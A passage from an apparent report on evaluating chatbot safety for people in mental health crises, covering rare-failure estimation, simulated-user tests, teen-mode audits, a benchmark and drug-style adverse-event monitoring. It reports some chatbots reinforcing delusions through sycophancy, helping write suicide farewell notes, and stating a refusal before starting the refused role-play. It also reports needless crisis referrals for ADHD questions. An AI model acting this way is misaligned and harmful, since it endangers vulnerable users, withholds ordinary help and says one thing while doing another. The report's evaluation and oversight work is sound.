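*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It approaches a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. For example, if replies of more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) are too rare to find by direct testing, a tester can first find the length that 10% of replies exceed. The tester then makes small changes to the prompts that produced those longer replies, keeps the changed prompts whose replies still exceed that length, and finds the length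 that 10% of the new replies exceed. The tester repeats these steps until enough replies exceed 20,000 tokens, then multiplies the shares of replies that passed each stage to estimate the probability of the rare event.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive lengths were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens. The first three stages each kept 10% of the replies, and about 33.5% of the last group reached the target:

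0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Sending the same number of random prompts directly would have produced only about one such reply. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%. Nearly all of the replies that reached the limit had used their whole allowance on hidden reasoning and contained no visible text.

Eshra and colleagues tested only for runaway length and endless repetition, and they tested the two commercial models only for length. These failures waste money and computing power but do not directly threaten anyone's health. Length is also easy to measure. To use RareTrap on crisis conversations, a tester would need a graded measure of harm, so that the method could tell a slightly bad reply from a worse one and search toward worse replies.

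RareTrap's estimates also depend on how it builds its prompts. It makes them from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a second language model, and they need not resemble anything a person would write. Changing the second model could change the estimate by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

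### Limits that all four methods share

Every forecast depends on which queries the tester expects. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and OpenAI's simulation assumes that new conversations will resemble recent ones. But how people use a model can change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A new model can also change how people use it. People may confide more in a warmer chatbot, and records of conversations with its colder predecessor wouldn't contain those messages. Using the most recent data reduces the error from changes over time, but not the error from changes that the new model itself causes.

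The methods also test one reply at a time. OpenAI's simulation can start in the middle of a long conversation, which makes it more realistic than a test with isolated questions, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model agrees a little too readily with a user's suspicions at every turn, each simulated reply may look acceptable because the old model's earlier replies did not reinforce those suspicions. The new model's own replies would build on one another over 50 exchanges only in real use. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates, but the published results do not show whether this holds for delusions that grow over weeks. Angell and colleagues suggest using a second model to play the user, which would make the forecast depend on how realistically that model behaves.

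Finally, an automated grader classifies replies as failures. As with OpenAI's crisis flags, even a tiny false-alarm rate can distort the count. One false alarm per 100,000 would account for more than a quarter of a measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000. Comparing forecasts with real outcomes does not reveal these errors, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of the replies that encourage a delusion both times, the forecast will still appear accurate. Before citing such a forecast in a safety case, a developer would need clinicians to check a sample of the replies, including some that the grader passed as safe.

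## Outside testing of products in use: Transluce's 2026 evaluation

Outside testers can check a chatbot without relying on its developer's grader, but they seldom see real conversations. Many therefore invent users and record how the chatbot answers. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published one of the largest such tests, on how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis.

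### Simulated users and automated judges

Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them difficult. A program played these users in conversations that averaged about 20 messages. The evaluation covers 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It includes more than 50,000 conversations, an average of about 650 per variant, or roughly four between each variant and each simulated user.

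Automated judges then scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviours. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory and were identified by Transluce during the work.

The method can fail if the simulated users don't talk like real ones or if the judges misread the replies. Transluce checked for both problems with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies scanned users' chats over a set period and sent only patterns. The same patterns had shaped the simulated users, so their resemblance to real users is partly built in. It is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with data not used to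 build them.

*K-Bench* (September 2026) compares its simulated patients' conversations directly with real conversations between people and AI, and describes itself as the first mental health benchmark to do so. Its conversations have up to 20 turns and also cover domestic violence and substance misuse.

### What improved, and what still goes wrong

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models were much more likely to help users reach another person for support.

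The fall in reinforced delusions is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 50 of the 157 simulated users had delusions or mania, and repeated conversations with the same user added no information, a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The gap between the worst newer model and the best older one is 33 points. With that margin of error, a difference between two newer models at 15% and 20% could easily be noise.

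*K-Bench* also reports that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations, even when the danger emerges gradually. Axios, however, mentions studies in which leading chatbots got better at spotting explicit statements of suicidal intent but still struggled with subtle cues over longer periods.

Most of the remaining problems in Transluce's results occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. A user may ask for a story or role-play about suicide, and recent models often help even when earlier details suggest that the story is about the user's own death. In a few cases, models helped write farewell notes to relatives. These requests are hard to handle because a novelist may ask for the same story, and refusing everyone would fail many people who are in no danger. The model has to tell these users apart by what they have already said. Transluce's chief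 scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are not good at detecting this distress and will still help with the task.

Chatbots now often combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, such as urging a user to seek support and then supplying the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older systems, which more often gave the harmful content with no warning. But a test that only checks for a helpline number would pass many harmful replies.

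### The app and the developer interface

Most outside testers reach a model through its API, the interface other companies use to build products. But the public mostly uses apps such as ChatGPT, where the developer can add instructions and safety features. If those additions worked well, tests through the API would make the app look more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their models behave in the apps compared with the API. Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to crisis resources, the models were generally no safer in the apps. This gives some support to using API tests as a guide to the apps, but it also suggests that the apps' extra safeguards do little to change what the models write. A banner may still help someone, but it can appear beside a harmful reply.

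The comparison excludes GPT-4o and other models of its generation because they are no longer available in their developers' apps. Transluce could test them only through the API and notes that they may have behaved differently for ordinary users. The range of 69% to 82% therefore applies to the models as accessed through the API, and doesn't show how ChatGPT behaved towards any particular user in 2025.

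### Why the percentages are not real-world rates

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies in real use. Transluce's lowest figure for newer models, 2%, is almost 400 times as high. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. OpenAI's researchers divided by all replies in their sample, including those about homework and computer code, while Transluce divided by conversations with simulated users in crisis. OpenAI also counted single replies, whereas each conversation Transluce counted gave the model about ten chances to fail.

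As with OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations, multiplying Transluce's percentages by the number of real users in crisis would not give a reliable count of failures. Transluce chose many of its users because they were difficult, and nobody knows how common such users are. The real number of failures could be much lower, or it could be higher if delusions grow over weeks, which a conversation of 20 messages is too short to capture.

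Even if a variant never endorsed suicide in 650 conversations, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 0.46%. That rate would allow about 5,500 failures a week among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week. The true upper bound is higher, because many of the 650 conversations were about psychosis or mania and the rest repeat the same few users.

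The percentages are much better suited to comparing models, because every model can be tested with the same simulated users. That is impossible with real people, who never have the same conversation twice. A fall from 75% to 20% with the same simulated users is strong evidence that the models changed, even though neither number applies to the public.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

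Simulated conversations reveal little about safeguards that work outside the chat, such as ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Common Sense Media tested these safeguards by opening accounts as a family would. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* compares more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the teen mode launched on 18 August 2026 and half from after.

For the dedicated alert test, staff played four teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with a defined crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and staff disclosed the crisis explicitly in every one. No alert arrived on any of the new accounts, as described in the section on OpenAI's October 2025 figures.

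During weeks of broader testing, four alerts did arrive. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within OpenAI's target of an hour but did not show when the worrying conversation had taken place. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might trigger no alert the first time they mention suicide.

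The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that alerts failed. The new accounts were free and the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so account type could also matter. One alert dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had little time to build up a history unless it predated the round. OpenAI attributes the missing alerts to a delay after accounts are linked. It put the delay at about three hours when checking a draft of the assessment, then added this to its help page. A new test could separate these explanations by using old and new accounts, both free and paid, all linked a day in advance.

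The institute also tested whether ChatGPT tells teenagers where to get help. In advance, three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's responses to these prompts included each kind of help.

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
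| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in responses naming a hotline is about 20 prompts and harder to attribute to chance. On suicide and self-harm prompts alone, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The Youth AI Safety Institute can't say whether the teen mode caused this, because the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. Its testers also did not measure how often they agreed with one another.

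According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise if more teenagers raise the subject, even while the share of crisis responses that include one falls. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing that share.

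The testers found other faults only because they used the real product. During a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager which of two responses they preferred. OpenAI had relied on users' preferences when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a person in psychosis is a poor judge of which answer is safer. In another test, ChatGPT said it wouldn't role-play a scene in which someone threatens self-harm, but began the scene in the next sentence.

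Some of the safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, generally gave no instructions for self-harm, and often gave advice that the clinical reviewers considered sound. The institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version isn't acting that differently from the old one, and that parents will have no way of noticing.

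Testers can call a safeguard broken only if they know what it is supposed to do. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said outright that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some extra protections apply in the meantime. If that is right, the test was too short to show that the system fails, though it did show that a child can spend at least a week in the adult version after stating their age. The institute also counts it as a failure that teenagers can leave the tutoring mode during hours set by their parents, but OpenAI says it designed the feature that way.

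### MentalHealthBench and ordinary conversations

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings have problems short of an emergency, such as stress at work or worry about a friend, and poor advice can hurt them too. OpenAI published MentalHealthBench on 23 September 2026 because most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it.

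The benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted scoring criteria, or about four per conversation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers.

A detailed score like this can show that a chatbot is safe but unhelpful, for example because it refers everyone who mentions a bad week to a crisis line. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar problem in ChatGPT, which offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not need one. Teenagers who constantly see such referrals may stop reading them. But an average score is poorly suited to detecting rare disasters. If all 5,262 criteria were weighted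 equally, one dangerous reply that failed four of them would lower the total by less than 0.1%.

OpenAI also has an interest in how its own models score. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can rerun it and challenge the criteria. But developers can also train on it, as they can on the user profiles and scoring rules that Transluce released, so scores on either evaluation may rise faster than safety improves.

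### What each test can detect

| Test | Best at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | A change in behaviour between models or versions | Broken alerts and other features outside the chat; very rare failures |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | A safeguard that does not work in the product as sold | Why it fails and how many families it affects |
| MentalHealthBench | Poor help in ordinary conversations | Rare but grave replies that barely change the average |

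Transluce's method could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 if someone had run it that week. Its results for GPT-4o came out six months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. For the method to work as post-market surveillance, someone would have to rerun the simulations at every release, including small updates that keep the same model name. Axios reports that Transluce plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026 and hopes to adapt them to eating disorders and manipulation. Releasing the tools would let others run the simulations at each update.

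Finding out that parents were not getting alerts required someone to link a parent account and wait for a message. Rerunning the simulations would not have revealed the problem, nor would a perfect score on MentalHealthBench. Only OpenAI could then check its records to find out whether the classifier had missed the conversation, a reviewer had dismissed it, or the message had never been sent.

### Access and independence

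Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The terms evidently allowed detailed publication, since Transluce released the transcripts, more than a million judging results, and figures that reflect badly on some of the three companies' models. It also published the agreement template and a disclosure that follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for describing the conditions of an outside evaluation.

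Even with the terms published, Transluce still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which searched their own users' chats and decided what the resulting patterns contained. If a company's search missed people who hint at suicide without naming it, Transluce's simulated users would probably underrepresent them too, and the test would look realistic while leaving out the hardest cases. Transluce could correct for this only with access to a random sample of conversations, which would raise serious privacy problems.

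Common Sense Media needed no such permission, because anyone can open an account. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings or the rating. The group receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It still gave the product the worst rating on its scale, which makes it seem unlikely that the funding made it lenient. The bigger problem was that the testers, working without OpenAI's help, did not know about the three-hour delay when they designed the alert test, which gave OpenAI grounds to dispute the result.

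The Youth AI Safety Institute asks OpenAI to give independent evaluators access before and after each release, along with datasets and the results of its internal safety tests. With such access, testers could have learned about the delay and OpenAI could have fixed the alerts before parents began to rely on them. But this access is voluntary, and companies have less reason to grant it if they have problems to hide, which is one argument for audits required by law.

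## Drug safety monitoring applied to chatbots

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot behaves badly, but not whether real people come to harm. To find that out, someone has to collect cases of harm and work out which ones the chatbot caused. Medicine has had national systems for this since the 1960s, and psychiatrists have begun to apply some of the same methods to chatbots.

### Thalidomide and the reporting systems

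The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 babies. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Germany and the obstetrician William McBride in Australia separately warned about the drug in late 1961, when it had been on sale for four years. McBride wrote to the *Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies had congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities. A doctor who saw one such baby could do little more than tell the manufacturer or write to a journal, so nobody put the cases together.

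Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 for doctors to report any reaction they suspected a medicine had caused, without having to prove it. Patients can now report too, and the reports go to the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers must by law pass on serious cases.

The US FDA has kept one database for drugs, FAERS, and another for medical devices, MAUDE. A drug company has 15 days to report a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention. A device maker usually has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. FAERS received almost 1.5 million cases in 2024 (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*).

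All these systems collect adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Getting from a report to a decision takes five steps:

1. A patient, doctor or company sends in a report.
2. Staff translate it into standard medical terms, so that a computer can count similar cases.
3. A statistical check or an alert reader notices a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new harm.
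4. Investigators read the individual reports and look for the same harm in trials and health records.
5. The regulator adds a warning, restricts who may take the drug, withdraws it, or concludes that the signal was a false alarm.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Reports alone do not reveal how many people have taken a drug without harm. Regulators therefore often compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio measures whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on all others. Here is an invented example:

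| | Reports mentioning delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 200) / (50 / 1,000) = 4

The most commonly used thresholds for a signal are at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if both shares were equal. If they were equal, a value of at least 4 would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. The value here is about 54, and chatbot A easily meets all three conditions.

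That does not mean chatbot A is four times as dangerous. Suppose it has 100 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million between them. Chatbot A has 0.4 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 5 per million, so the chatbot with the signal has the lower rate. The ratio also changes when unrelated reports arrive. If 200 more people reported that chatbot A had given them bad tax advice, its ratio would fall from 4 to 2, although the number of reported delusions had not changed.

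A harm that all chatbots share is even harder to detect this way. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy is a general property of current language models. If every chatbot fed delusions equally, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out. An investigator would have to compare chatbots with another product, such as social media.

### Observed against expected

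When the number of users is known, investigators can compare the observed number of cases with the number they would expect if the product had no effect:

expected cases = background rate × number of users × time

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, if a chatbot had a billion users and no effect on their risk of suicide, about 90,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, or almost 250 a day. Many would have recent conversations in their accounts, and some would have talked about their despair.

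The expected number depends heavily on who the users are. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the US rate for 2022 as 14.2 per 100,000. At that rate, the expected number would be 142,000.

This uncertainty can hide a great deal of harm. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, causing 900 extra deaths a year. A count of 90,000 typically varies by about 300 through chance, so 900 extra deaths would stand out if we knew the expected number exactly. But an error of only 0.1 per 100,000 in the background rate shifts the expected number by 1,000, more than the 900 deaths the chatbot caused. Thalidomide was much easier to catch because it multiplied the rate of a rare outcome by about 13.

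The observed number is missing too, because nobody has tried to count all suicides among users. Lawsuits and news reports have publicized a small number of deaths, and comparing those with 90,000 would be worthless, though it would make chatbots look very safe. For a meaningful comparison, an investigator would have to match accounts with death records, then look at a narrow group over a short period, such as adults in the month after their chatbot use rose sharply.

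### What could show causation

Experts often use a scale from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden to judge whether a drug caused the harm described in a single report. Its main categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, and two more cover reports that cannot be judged, either for now or permanently. The experts consider whether the harm began after the person started the drug, whether it faded when they stopped (a positive dechallenge), whether it returned when they started again (a positive rechallenge), and whether something else could explain it.

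Even for drugs, reviewers can rarely be certain that the product caused the harm. Only 0.4% of the FAERS cases from 2024 included a positive rechallenge, which a rating of "certain" requires. Ha and colleagues had three experts judge 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event, many from patients on several drugs. The experts rated a causal link unlikely in 61% of the pairs, probable in 26%, possible in 12% and certain in 1.5%. There were "certain" ratings only because the researchers had deliberately added such cases.

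Chatbot cases are difficult on all of these points. Timing can mislead because illness may lead to heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had been diagnosed with psychosis and had been on medication for six weeks when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. That use may have hindered his recovery, but it came too late to explain why he fell ill.

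If a patient improves after they stop using a chatbot (dechallenge), it is hard to tell whether stopping helped, because they have often just entered hospital, where they also get medication and sleep. Other causes are also common. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. After a suicide, neither dechallenge nor rechallenge (resuming use) is possible.

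Most single reports about chatbots would therefore probably rate no higher than "possible", which matters for any plan to have language models sort them. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, the best setup agreed with the experts on about 80% of pairings but did far worse on "possible" than on the other main categories.

Comparison groups give stronger evidence, as long as the groups are alike. Distressed people often seek help from chatbots, so heavy users may have more crises than light users even if the chatbot has no effect. Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication. One remedy is to compare the same people at different times, for example before and after an update they did not choose.

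A better remedy is to assign users to versions at random, as chatbot companies already do in A/B tests. OpenAI ran such a test before its April 2025 update, but used it to measure what users liked. Suppose a company gives the old version to five million users and the new one to another five million. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 3,500 people in each group. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 160 between the groups, so a 10% rise under the new version, or 350 people, would be detectable. Suicides are too rare for this method, since only about nine would be expected in each group per week. Drug regulators seldom get a randomised comparison of this size.

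Signs of mental illness in a conversation are not a diagnosis, so health records matter too. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The logs could show what the chatbot wrote before a patient's symptoms worsened, and the records whether the patient was already ill.

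### Clinical studies so far

Two studies of hospital records and one collection of reports provide the best numbers on chatbot-associated psychosis to date.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt, US | Human Line Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Psychiatric records | Psychiatric records | Online form for people reporting harm |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
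| People covered | 53,974 patients | 215,712 patients | 185 reports |
| Main result | 38 patients possibly harmed (0.07%) | 28 patients with psychosis worsened by chatbot use (0.013%) | 102 reports describing delusions (55%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 6 patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Not examined as an outcome | 4 deaths, 11 reports of suicidal thoughts |

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the Danish study led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned of chatbot-fuelled delusions in 2023. The team searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and two researchers read the 181 notes that matched. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms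 or ease loneliness.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Mentions of harm rose over time, but part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The study cannot show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked only at patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. They separated patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis from those who had delusions about AI and those who used it for ordinary things such as recipes. Of the 28 patients in the first group, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users. The team judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18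 patients and set off new ones in only three who had previously been healthy.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but doctors also search harder for a trigger when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to record the chatbot's role. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That time makes up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The excess is consistent with both GPT-4o's known sycophancy and the rapid growth in chatbot use.

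The Danish figure, which covers every kind of psychiatric harm, is five times as high as the American one. For delusions alone, it is 11 in 53,974, or 0.02%, which is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the two are not comparable. OpenAI counted possible signs among all users in one week, while Vanderbilt counted documented cases among psychiatric patients over more than three years.

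Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 95 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners or friends, all collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. In half of the 102 reports with delusions, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Isolation was the most common outcome (57%), followed by relationship breakdown (33%), and 17% mentioned losing a job. Morrin and colleagues call the results "preliminary signal detection", which corresponds to the third of the five steps above. They did not verify any of the accounts. Two of the team receive OpenAI funding for other research.

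The evidence on suicide is much weaker. The four deaths come from unverified second-hand reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* adds at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. These cases are a good reason to investigate, but none of these studies compares the suicide rate of chatbot users with that of similar people who do not use chatbots.

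### Who would report, and what they would leave out

A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots would depend on someone connecting the harm with the product. Doctors do this for drugs because they prescribed them, but they may not know that a patient talks to a chatbot. Patients with delusions often do not think anything is wrong. In the Human Line Project reports, the share of relatives and friends who mentioned a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher than the share of affected people who did. Families can report some of the harms that doctors and patients miss, if they know about the conversations.

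Even for drugs, common estimates are that more than 90% of adverse reactions go unreported. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, note that people using online treatments are unlikely to report harm on their own initiative, even when they have a way to do so. Allan Brooks did write to OpenAI, three times, and got no useful answer. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, written in April 2026, Reiter says that harmful incidents with medicines and devices must be reported in the UK and many other countries, but found no comparable duty for chatbots. Feedback from users goes to the companies, which treat it as commercially sensitive. (Newer laws on chatbots and general-purpose models create some reporting duties of their own.)

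The wording of a form influences what people report. The Human Line Project's form for relatives asked directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme. The form did not ask about earlier mental illness, and only 9% of the second-hand reports mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of the first-hand ones. An investigator relying on relatives would therefore see far more apparently healthy people falling ill.

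Publicity can create a signal or enlarge one. If news coverage led 40 more people to report delusions linked to chatbot A, its ratio in the example would rise from 4 to 6.7 with no change in the chatbot. In the Human Line Project data, most of the reported harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a broader memory feature during that period. But the support group also began collecting these reports in August, and people are more likely to report recent events. The dates alone cannot distinguish the effect of the product changes from the effect of when the reports were collected.

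ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the same reports, which may simply reflect its popularity. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many people use each chatbot, preferably by age and hours of use, and only the companies have those figures. Pharmacies and insurers hold similar data on drugs, so drug regulators depend less on the manufacturer.

Frequent updates make the counts harder to use. If chatbot A's 200 reports were spread evenly over ten versions, each version would have only 20. A version would then meet all three thresholds only if at least four of its reports mentioned delusions, and a version in use for five days might never collect 20 reports. Users seldom know which version they used, so the company would have to attach the version, date and memory settings to each report automatically.

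Finally, chatbot harms have no agreed name, and a database needs one to group them. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that recognising AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition could help regulators such as the MHRA to log cases. They also warn that this recognition might turn a handful of anecdotes into an official syndrome, and that "AI psychosis" implies a cause nobody has proved. A reporting code could avoid much of this problem by recording "delusions during chatbot use" without making it a diagnosis.

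Exposure is much easier to track for chatbots than for drugs because the company usually has a record of all of it. A patient may forget how many pills they took, but a chat log shows every message and when it was sent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share anonymised adverse event data with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which no harm followed. Those cases would provide some of the comparisons that voluntary reports lack.

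### British rules for digital mental health tools

In Great Britain, makers of mental health software that counts as a medical device must already report serious incidents. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) explains stricter rules on post-market surveillance that took effect there in June 2025. To help these makers understand what they must report under the new rules, the MHRA added examples to its guidance, including wrong assessments by AI, faults in virtual reality therapy, and therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions.

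Research on these tools has provided little information about harm. The MHRA cites a 2023 review of 23 trials, of which only 26%, or about six, reported adverse events in their main results. According to Hall and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the review, only 17%, or about four, examined whether the events were related to the treatment. Thirteen of the trials also excluded people with more serious mental illness, who may be the most likely to be harmed. A tool can therefore finish its trials with no reported harms because researchers excluded these people and did not count adverse events.

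### Why device law seldom reaches a general chatbot

The British duty does not usually apply to ChatGPT because Britain, like the US, classifies a product as a medical device based on its intended use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, but the same chatbot sold as a general assistant normally is not, even if millions of depressed people use it. US law also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, which can exempt many "wellness" apps from device rules.

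The FDA's advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore left out the products most people in distress use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the FDA had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. It also cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024.

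On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds and asked for comments on how to assess risk, test the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. A discussion paper creates no duties, and the FDA cannot widen that definition by itself.

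In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, an opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Ms Ramos propose regulating chatbots much as the FDA regulates drugs, with testing before release and public reporting of all adverse effects afterwards. Approval before release would be hard to apply to a product with thousands of uses and frequent updates. Reporting would be easier to require on its own, because a company can report a death or a psychotic episode without first proving that its chatbot treats anything. But under current rules, a small company that claims its chatbot treats depression takes on device reporting duties, while a company with a billion users avoids them by making no such claim. Basing the duty on exposure, such as the number of users who show signs of crisis, would remove this incentive to avoid treatment claims.

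## Incident reporting: aviation's confidential system and the AI incident databases

Drug regulators learn about a harm mainly after it has reached patients. Aviation staff also report near misses, and the United States has run a confidential system for such reports since 1976.

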